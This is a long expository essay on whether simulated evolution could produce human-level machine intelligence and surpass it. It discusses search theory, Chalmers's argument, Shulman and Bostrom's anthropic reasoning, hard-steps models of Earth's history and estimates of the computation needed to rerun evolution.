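# Could artificial evolution produce human-level machine intelligence and then far surpass it without anyone understanding the result?

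## Evolutionary search and the argument built on it

Evolutionary search uses variation and selection to search for good designs on a computer. It keeps a population of candidates, which may be programs, timetables or the settings of a neural network. It makes altered copies of them, scores each one, and breeds the next round from those that score better. The method is modelled on Darwinian evolution, which *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011) describes as a two-step process of random variation and selection. Both steps are easy to program. The people who run the search must be able to tell a better candidate from a worse one, but they don't have to know how a good candidate works.

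An old argument about artificial intelligence starts from the fact that natural selection produced the human brain without a plan or foresight. Computers can run selection too, and can get through generations far faster than animals breed. A big enough search might therefore produce a machine at human level, meaning one that can match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. If the search kept running, it might go on to produce machines better than the best people across those tasks, and nobody would need a theory of how intelligence works at either stage.

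### A search for one hundred ones

Theorists have long studied evolutionary search on a toy problem that shows every part of the method. Each candidate is a string of 100 binary digits, and the target is the string of all ones. The fitness test, the rule that scores each candidate, counts the ones.

The search begins with a string of 100 ones and zeros chosen by coin tosses, so about fifty will be ones. To create variation, the computer copies the string and flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/100, which changes one digit on average. Selection follows: the mutant replaces its parent if it has at least as many ones, and otherwise the computer discards it. One round of variation and selection is a generation. The population is as small as it can be, with one parent and one child. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) explain in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary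 algorithm* that researchers turned to this simplified version because the fuller algorithms are so hard to analyse mathematically.

The search needs about a thousand trials on average. *Fitness Probability Distribution of Bit-Flip Mutation* (2013) gives the exact expectation as 1,069.54, and a simulation of 1,000 runs in the same paper averaged 1,058.60, give or take 22. Using the best possible mutation rate, 0.0117 instead of 0.01, reduces the expected number by only about a dozen trials.

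Progress is quick at first and slow at the end. While fifty zeros remain, a mutant that corrects one of them and changes nothing else turns up about once in five trials. When one zero remains, such a mutant turns up about once in 270, so the last digit takes up a quarter of the search. The proof in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) rests on this pattern. If s zeros remain in a string of n digits, the expected gain per trial is at least s/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the waiting times for every value of s gives a total that grows like n·ln n. Hwang and colleagues derive a more precise formula, which begins e·n·ln n − 1.89·n. These terms give about 1,063 trials for 100 digits and about 2,500 for 200. Doubling the length of the string squares the number of possible strings but multiplies the expected number of trials by less than two and a half.

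Practical versions work with several candidates at once. With several mutants per generation, the number of generations drops almost in proportion. For a 50-digit string, *Fitness Probability Distribution of Bit-Flip Mutation* fits the number of generations as roughly 11 + 425/λ, where λ is the number of mutants per generation. Using ten mutants instead of one cuts the number of generations from about 436 to about 54, but raises the total number of trials from about 436 to about 540. Parallel hardware therefore shortens the search without reducing the total computation. Many algorithms also use crossover, which builds a child from pieces of two parents. Hwang and colleagues point to problems that crossover and mutation together can solve in a reasonable time, while the one-parent method needs exponential time.

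### When the score gives no direction

With the same target and mutation, the fitness test could instead give the complete string of ones a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0. A string with 99 ones would then score no higher than a string with none. Every mutant short of the target would tie with its parent and replace it, so the search would wander at random.

Doerr (2020) reports in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* that this "needle" problem takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ trials for n digits, or 2 × 10³⁰ for 100 digits. A computer running a billion trials per second would finish the counting version in about a microsecond and the needle version in about sixty trillion years. Evolution does slightly worse than plain guessing, which would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials on average, because about 37 percent of its mutants are exact copies of the parent and waste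 a trial.

A cleverer method would not help much either. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), no method can do better on a needle problem than querying strings at random without repeats, which on average means going through half of them. Needle problems are as hard as search problems get, according to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), even though they can be described very briefly, with little more than the position of the needle.

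The two tasks differ in their fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape arranges all the candidates so that strings differing in one digit are neighbours, with each candidate's score as its height. Under the counting rule, the ground rises toward the target from everywhere, while under the all-or-nothing rule it is flat except for one spike. Most interesting problems lie between these extremes, and their landscapes have local peaks, which are candidates that no small change improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere.

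The time needed to leave a local peak depends on how many digits must change together before the score goes up again. Doerr gives the waiting time for a string of n digits as of the order of nᵏ when k digits must change at once. For a 100-digit string, a gap of two digits takes roughly ten thousand trials and a gap of five roughly ten billion. The wait is longer still in a "trap" landscape, where the score rises as the search moves away from the target. The search ends up on a local peak where all 100 digits are wrong and must all flip in the same trial. The expected wait is then nⁿ, or 10²⁰⁰ trials, far longer than blind guessing would take.

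So the size of the search space is a poor guide to how many trials a search needs. Every one of these cases had 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, yet the number of trials ranged from a thousand to 10²⁰⁰. Neither the objection that the space of possible minds is too vast to search nor the reply that evolution finds its way through vast spaces is convincing until we know whether small improvements can lead to the goal. A pass-or-fail test of whether a program can do everything a person can do would not guide the search, because all programs below human level would fail it equally. A usable test has to give those programs partial credit, even when they are far below human level, and the credit has to favor changes that lead toward it. This is harder than in the toy problem, where whoever wrote the counting rule already knew the answer string, because nobody has such a string for intelligence.

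### Three other routes

Gradient training, the usual way to train neural networks, uses calculus to find which direction to change each of a network's numerical settings to reduce the error. It then changes all the settings slightly at once. Evolutionary search uses only the score and tries changes to find out which ones help.

Brain emulation would copy an intelligence that already exists by simulating a brain neuron by neuron. It involves no search for a new design.

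An AI that redesigns itself would choose its changes by reasoning about how it works, as in the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Mutation involves no such reasoning, and the system under selection can be unaware that it is being changed.

### From Turing to Chalmers

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report published only after his death, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. One kind was "genetical or evolutionary search", in which "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming).

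In 1950, Turing suggested that programmers write a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's, teach it, see how well it learns, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. He also expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. That is in slight tension with his second reason, since tracing the cause of a weakness takes some knowledge of the machine's inner workings.

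Fogel, Owens and Walsh simulated evolution on a computer in *Intelligent decision making through a simulation of evolution* (1966) and described the work at book length in *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (1966). They regarded prediction as a prerequisite of intelligent behaviour, so they evolved machines to predict. Each candidate was a finite-state machine, which has a handful of internal states and, for each symbol it reads, outputs a symbol and moves to another state. Three parent machines produced three mutants, all six took the same prediction test, and the best three became the next parents. After every five rounds, the best machine had to predict the next symbol in the sequence. One sequence was a repeating twelve-digit pattern, and another experiment used the prime numbers. Although this task is very far from what people would call thinking, it suits evolutionary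 search because a machine that predicts some symbols correctly can outscore one that predicts fewer.

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) pointed out that intelligent animals had evolved on separate branches of the animal kingdom, including octopuses and mammals. He argued that this should give engineers "great confidence" that they could soon produce intelligence too. He compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He estimated that AI lacked the necessary computing power by a factor of about a million.

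Moravec also recognized the needle-in-a-haystack problem. He wrote that finding the best assembly of many parts usually takes a number of trials exponential in the number of parts. If a search works in stages, perfecting small assemblies and then combining them, the number of trials is exponential only in the size of each stage. For 100 binary choices, a single search takes 2¹⁰⁰ trials, while ten stages of ten choices each take about ten thousand, plus some overhead for planning. He thought biological evolution had worked this way, from molecules to cells to organs to animals. Whether a given problem can be divided into such stages again depends on its landscape.

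*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a sceptical reply kept in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that even a billion times more processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day. It suggests that the computers of 1976 could already reach that level if programmed well enough, but grants that the shortest path may include Moravec's million-fold increase in power. It also objects to using animal brains as a guide to design, because engineers can use some designs that were never open to evolution. This implies that engineers need not copy nature, but also that a search confined to small steps will miss designs that foresight could reach.

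In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that machines would equal humans within forty years. He considered mobility the critical factor because a mobile machine, like a mobile animal, has to evolve a richer knowledge of a changing world. He later stressed that this kind of gradual path doesn't require great theories or insights, though they can help, because natural intelligence also evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms.

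The philosopher David Chalmers extended the argument to machines more intelligent than humans. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that, in a talk at that year's Singularity Summit in New York, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to produce them, probably inside a simulated world. He is more guarded in the written version, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which lists artificial evolution beside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming. He expects little of direct programming but does not rule out the others, and he concedes that all of these paths had proved surprisingly difficult.

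His terms help define "far" in claims that machines will far surpass people. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His threshold for AI is somewhat lower than human level as defined above, since an average person cannot match experts across most intellectual tasks.

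### The four premises

Chalmers's evolutionary argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do it, he argues, then people can do it before long, and they will unless something stops them. He supports the step from evolution to people by noting that evolution worked without intelligence, whereas engineers can use theirs. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine the same inference in *How hard is artificial intelligence?*

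As it stands, that argument favours no particular method. If engineers succeeded by understanding the brain, or by gradient training, it would have been right. The claim that evolution itself, run on computers, could do the work is more specific and needs more support. It comes to four premises:

1. Evolution made human intelligence, so a search by variation and selection can find it.
2. On computers, such a search can run far faster than it did in nature.
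3. Nobody need understand the product in order to produce it.
4. The process will keep working past human level.

The premises can fail separately. The first bases a claim of general ability on one success, which may have needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers responds by rewording his own premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who believes it took extraordinary luck now rejects the premise itself. This makes the point of disagreement clearer but gives no evidence about how lucky the process was. Such evidence is hard to get because, as Shulman and Bostrom stress, however rarely intelligence evolves, observers will find that it evolved on their own planet.

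Even if luck played no great part, the second premise could be false in practice. A computer can run a generation of bit strings in a microsecond, but a generation of creatures that must grow, learn and act in a rich world takes far more computation. The number of generations required also depends on the fitness landscape.

The third premise makes the argument attractive to people who doubt that anyone will soon have a theory of intelligence, but it is in tension with the second. Turing expected his search to be faster than nature's partly because the experimenter would see why a candidate failed, and Chalmers expects people to be faster than evolution because they can use their intelligence. A wholly blind search would have to do without any speed that comes from insight. A defender can answer that people can understand how to search without understanding what the search finds, just as a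 breeder may know a great deal about breeding without knowing anything about brains.

The argument's first three premises lead only to a machine that matches human intelligence. There is no known case on Earth of selection producing general intelligence beyond that level, so the fourth premise needs separate support. Chalmers tries to support it with the idea that artificial evolution is an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligence.

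The strongest AI systems of 2026 came mainly from gradient training, so the question is now partly what evolution can contribute alongside it.

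## Does our own evolution show that search can find intelligence?

Most people in this debate accept that evolution produced human intelligence, but they disagree about how much that one success proves. Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that Chalmers's version combines, only one of which involves running evolution on computers.

They call the more general one the argument from problem difficulty. It has four premises:

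1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

The premise about engineers needs separate evidence, such as signs that programmers keep finding clever new methods. Anyone confident enough in programmers does not need to appeal to evolution, since sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that blind search cannot.

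The argument from evolutionary algorithms rests on the same two claims about evolution, and on a third, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human beings. Its conclusion is that evolutionary search will produce comparable results. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that computers will be fast enough without huge savings in computation. The earlier step from "evolution produced intelligence" to "intelligence is not hard for evolution" is also a problem. If evolution produced intelligence on Earth by a fluke, a computer that reran the whole history of life would probably produce no intelligent creatures.

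### One success and an unknown number of failures

Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could tell two scenarios apart. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, the fitness landscape resembles the counting problem. Small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, the landscape resembles the needle problem. There is no such path, and evolution finds a workable design by chance on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

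Whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have nobody on them to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when evidence can be observed only where certain events have produced observers. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence suggests that it is not very hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence on Earth does not support the same inference.

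Eric Baum argued that evolution could not have found intelligence by a brute-force search of possible genomes, because too few creatures have lived on Earth. He estimated very roughly that there have been between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰, and even 10⁴⁰ trials would solve a needle problem of only about 130 binary digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite the estimate but object that Baum did not consider that there may be many planets. With enough planets, intelligence will evolve somewhere through extraordinary luck, and the intelligent beings there will look back on the history of a single planet just as we do.

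The number of planets would have to be immense, though. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a universe with far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets would most likely contain no intelligent observers. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that odds better than one in 10²⁴ per habitable planet would mean there is other intelligent life in the observable universe, which is therefore far too small for the extreme scenario. Some cosmological theories make the whole universe infinite, in which case even extremely unlikely events happen somewhere. So odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ are only worth worrying about if some such theory is true, but odds of one in a million, or one in 10²⁰, don't depend on one.

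### Does our existence count as evidence?

Shulman and Bostrom approach this with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. They all know the set-up but can't see or talk to one another. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

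One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, which tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. The number then favours heads, because all ten people in the heads case live in the first ten rooms, while only ten of the thousand in the tails case do. The probability of heads is

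(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99 percent.

The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, your existence should make you favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. She therefore starts out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning her room number then shifts the odds a hundredfold toward heads, which brings her to fifty-fifty.

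The two approaches differ far more when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under self-sampling every member finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, whichever scenario is true, so the observation doesn't change the odds. Self-indication multiplies each scenario's probability by the number of observers like us it produces, and Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many as Hard Intelligence. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepted self-indication would still favor Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶ and, as Shulman and Bostrom remark, should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on it.

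Shulman illustrates the appeal of the self-indication rule with a radio show. The host tosses a coin and phones one number from the directory on heads, or a hundred numbers on tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Under self-indication, existing is something like getting the call. A critic can reply that the people in the directory already existed and might never have been called, whereas nobody waits to find out whether they will exist.

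The self-indication rule also has consequences that many people can't accept. It settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, the rule makes that universe certain. It can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, because simulated people could vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Someone who accepts all this can be nearly certain that intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce. Even then, the rule does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if it evolved quickly and reliably, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no visible neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication leaves room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than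 once per solar system, which is still far more common than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Another way to reject the selection effect, which *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) attributes to Whitmire, is a reply to the physicist Brandon Carter's argument about the origin of life. Carter reasoned that, given that we are here, the probability of life on Earth is 1 whether life starts easily or not, so by Bayes' theorem life's presence here is no evidence either way. Whitmire replies that we should judge known evidence as if we had not yet seen it, and before life began on Earth, it was much more likely to begin if beginning was easy. Applied to intelligence, this reasoning would favour the easy scenario by the same factor as self-indication does. It is convincing if someone picked Earth in advance, but much less so if we are asking about Earth only because it produced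 us, and we can't determine from the fossil record which view to take.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who reject self-indication need evidence beyond what the selection effect alone could produce. The effect guarantees that intelligent observers will find every innovation that intelligence requires among their own ancestors, but not that they will find any particular trait on other branches of the tree of life. Suppose, in an example from Shulman and Bostrom, that we initially consider two hypotheses equally likely, that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers like us and that it exists on 100 percent of them. Finding it on Earth makes the 100 percent hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1 percent hypothesis, by the same arithmetic as in the coin toss.

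Several kinds of clever animal are on branches of the evolutionary tree other than ours. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Its descendants include earthworms as well as octopuses, which can remember, signal visually and use tools, and have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test by recognizing their own reflections.

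Evolution therefore got from something like a worm to learning, memory and tool use more than once on Earth. That is strong evidence against a nearly impassable barrier between these stages. It also lowers the overall probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, because a barrier here was one of the possible reasons it would be.

Crows and octopuses behave intelligently, but we may be able to learn less from them than it seems, because nobody knows whether their brains work in a way that could scale up to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. If an octopus's brain is similarly limited, the fact that it evolved easily doesn't much help anyone trying to build a general intelligence.

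The various lineages may also have inherited the same lucky trait. Eyes evolved many times, yet all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and eyes in widely separated lineages use some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, the wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that was extremely unlikely to evolve and that every later clever brain depends on. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems themselves evolved only once. This is less of a problem for engineers than for biologists, because engineers can study living neurons and copy what they find, but a search that starts from copied neurons has already had a lot of help.

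No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that getting from animal intelligence to human intelligence is hard, or only that the first species to get there stops the others by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct. Shulman is left with three possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to reach from the wormlike ancestor, the ancestor happened to have an unusually extendible brain, or there is a hard step between clever animals and people.

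### Hard steps and the time left on Earth

The timing of our evolution is also evidence. In 1983, Carter compared how long evolution took to produce people with how long the Sun would keep the Earth habitable. The two times have no obvious connection, but they were within a factor of about two of each other. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet, and that a typical time close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. He therefore favored a third possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the Sun allows. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would do so by luck, often not long before they became uninhabitable.

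Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, explains this with hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so unlikely that their expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. He compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with one die, which takes 42 throws on average. This is easy if there is time for hundreds of throws. If there is time for only a dozen, it is a hard step, and about three in four series of throws will fail.

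Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson that shows why the time a step took in a successful attempt may not reveal how hard the step was. Each person has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five. In one such success, the three longest times were 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. We can't tell from these times which lock averages 100 hours, and we still couldn't if it averaged a million years.

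This happens because a very unlikely event is about equally unlikely in every minute of the window. Suppose that k such events all happen within a window of length T. Their dates are then scattered like k points thrown at random onto a line of length T. The points cut the line into k + 1 pieces, and by symmetry the expected length of each piece is

T / (k + 1).

The last piece is the time that remains after intelligence arrives. The difficulty of each step has dropped out of the formula altogether.

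Carter estimates that the Earth stays habitable for about 6 billion years. With six hard steps, the expected gap is 6/7, or about 0.86 billion years, and intelligence should arrive after about 5.1 billion years. In fact, about 5 billion years have passed and about 1 billion remain. The six steps he suggests are the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, complex cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and people. The gaps between the steps with known dates range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. He originally estimated only one or two steps, because he then expected the Earth to stay habitable for about 10 billion years, and a single step should come halfway through that period.

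The model also limits how much luck our evolution can have involved. The chance that all k steps are over within a fraction f of the window, given that they all happen within it, is fᵏ. If f is 0.8 and there are seven steps, 21 percent of planets where intelligence evolved would have got there as early as Earth did, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. With 20 steps it would be about 1 percent, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. So the evolution from worm to human can't have been just one lucky step after another.

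Below that limit, the dates are poor evidence of how many hard steps there were. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) compares a single-step model with a multi-step one and finds that they fit almost equally well, with scores of 5.66 and 6.23 (lower is better). The dates are even weaker evidence of how hard each step was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the probability of the observed dates levels off at a constant above zero as the expected waiting times go to infinity, so no waiting time is too long to fit the dates. They start from a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and conclude that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by a huge margin. The size of that margin depends a good deal on the upper limit they choose for the prior, and they acknowledge that this choice introduces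 an assumption.

Most of this luck may be irrelevant to a search on a computer. People who evolve programs don't have to wait for cells or sex to evolve, because the computer and the programmer supply whatever the programs need to be copied and varied. Even if complex cells arise on only one planet in a billion, what happens there afterwards could be ordinary for a planet that has them.

### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

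Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps and that people arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become habitable for them. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, 91 percent of the way through the Earth's history so far. Animals and complex cells need less, but they too probably had to wait until about 2.2 billion years ago for enough.

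Advocates of hard steps point out that the steps on their lists seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations that don't require the steps to be improbable. The first organisms to make a transition may have filled the available niche and kept later ones out. Or several lineages may have made it, and all but one died out without a trace. Mills and colleagues mention a group of amoebas that took in a photosynthesizing bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the much older event that gave plants their chloroplasts. Biologists know of three such species. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognize them as a second case.

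Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-step model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) grants that any single transition might have waited for the right conditions. But the transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth will remain habitable. Hard steps predict both facts, which he would otherwise consider a remarkable coincidence. He also asks why we see no sign of other intelligent life if no step on the way to humans was unlikely.

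Carter had already considered the oxygen objection. He thought oxygen built up because of one of the hard steps, probably the origin of sex, which led to new kinds of organisms whose remains locked carbon away underground. On that view, waiting for oxygen meant waiting for a lucky event. Mills and colleagues think the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had started.

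Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines parts of both views. He keeps the hard steps but adds delays after them, during which the next step can't yet happen because the planet is still changing. If the delays add up to Δ in a window of length T, the expected date of the last of k steps is (kT + Δ)/(k + 1). He uses a window of 5.7 billion years, with people arriving 80 percent of the way through it, at about 4.6 billion years. Without delays, four steps fit best. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the expected date is 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three, so the best fit is between two and three.

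Astronomers may be able to use telescopes to find out which of the two pictures is right. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find almost none, because he thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself a hard step. We would learn little about brains from either result.

### From clever animals to people

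The candidate that matters most for machine intelligence is the last one, the origin of *Homo sapiens* or something close to it. It is also the one that appears in all eight published lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues compare. Watson considers it unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. The timing model allows for one hard step this recent, but makes a second very unlikely. If there were six steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the others also falls within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.6 percent.

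Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest why the step might be so hard. They think two transitions stand out from the rest, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in these two cases the interpreter also depends on the code. In a cell, for example, genes specify the machinery that reads them. Evolution therefore has to get both parts working together, and either part alone may be useless. This resembles a gap in a fitness landscape where several digits must flip at once. They offer as a conjecture the idea that such gaps make technological species rare.

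A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, goes further and argues that designing a general intelligence from scratch may be computationally intractable. It proposes that human intelligence has a "hard" module, which appeared by sheer luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and an "easy" one, which ordinary selection then improved quickly. This would explain why human intelligence took so long to emerge but then developed quickly. The argument relies on an analogy with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with size. Commenters pointed out that the analogy is weak because a problem can be very hard in its largest cases, or when only the best solution will do, and still be manageable when any human-level solution is enough.

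Mills and colleagues, however, doubt that a sharp break separates people from other animals. They quote a comparative study by Roth and Dicke that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without precursors in other animals. Human-like intelligence may even have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals. But these relatives shared most of our evolutionary history, so evolving twice among them would not rule out an earlier hard step in a common ancestor. And although precursors gave evolution something to build on, they don't show that each remaining change was an improvement.

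If evolving language is a barrier to human-level intelligence, a search on a computer could get around it in a way that apes could not, by learning from the enormous amount of text people have written. But that success would depend on language that humans had already evolved, so it would not show whether evolution could produce language again.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats this conclusion. It seems right, but it is weaker than it sounds. They find strong support for the claim that intelligence is not hard to evolve, but only under the self-indication assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, the support is mixed and perhaps moderate, and they accept that the data still fit the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

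Our own evolution shows that selection can produce human-level intelligence, since it has done so at least once, but we can't infer from this how many attempts a search would need. Suppose that evolution, restarted from animals as clever as crows, would reach human level on one planet in ten. A search that matched nature's efforts would then need about ten runs, and so ten times the computing of a single run. If the odds were one in a billion, it would need about a billion runs, and engineers would have to find a much better way to search than nature's. We can't choose between these figures by studying crows and octopuses, or from fossil dates, because the dates would be much the same whether the odds of a hard step were one in ten or one in a billion.

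## How much computation and time would it take to repeat evolution?

Even if luck were no obstacle and a single run of evolution were enough, repeating it on a computer could take too much total computation or too much time. Adding chips saves time only when they can work in parallel, and in evolution each generation has to wait for the one before. A search could therefore need a feasible amount of computation and still take thousands of years, or it could be quick but need more chips than anyone could build.

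Engineers count total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They measure speed in FLOPS, the number of these operations per second.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on nervous systems. The fitness test is usually the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation, and a test of intelligence would probably have to simulate a brain while it develops, learns and thinks. So they ask how many neurons existed in nature at any one time.

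Insects dominate the neuron count, with about 10¹⁹ of them alive today. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures, to get 10²⁵. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether, so they hardly affect the total.

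Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a run of a billion years covers their whole history. To get through it in one year, a computer would have to simulate all the neurons at a billion times their natural speed. The speed it needs is

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron = 10³⁴ × FLOPS per neuron.

The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The per-neuron figures below are Shulman and Bostrom's, and the last column gives the totals calculated from them.

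| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Models that treat groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times too low for their own inputs and should be about 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each neuron would be simulated with one operation about every seventeen minutes, but their least demanding model needs at least one per second.

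The correction strengthens their conclusion. They compared the range with the K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and noted that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. They wrote that even a century of this would not close the gap. A century at that pace would make a machine about 10¹⁵ times faster. It would then run at 10³¹ FLOPS, which is the bottom of the printed range but a thousand times too slow for the bottom of the corrected one.

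All these speeds are for a machine that runs for a year, or about 30 million seconds, so the total computation is between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar count in a forecast of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparing it with several biological quantities. The largest, the "evolution anchor", was all the computation animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

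Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her working. She took the typical animal to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credited with 10,000 FLOPS. She assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but only because that end assumes the neuron model that needs the least computation. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, their 10²⁵ neurons perform 10²⁵ operations per second, the same as Cotra's worms. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, their total would be about four million times hers.

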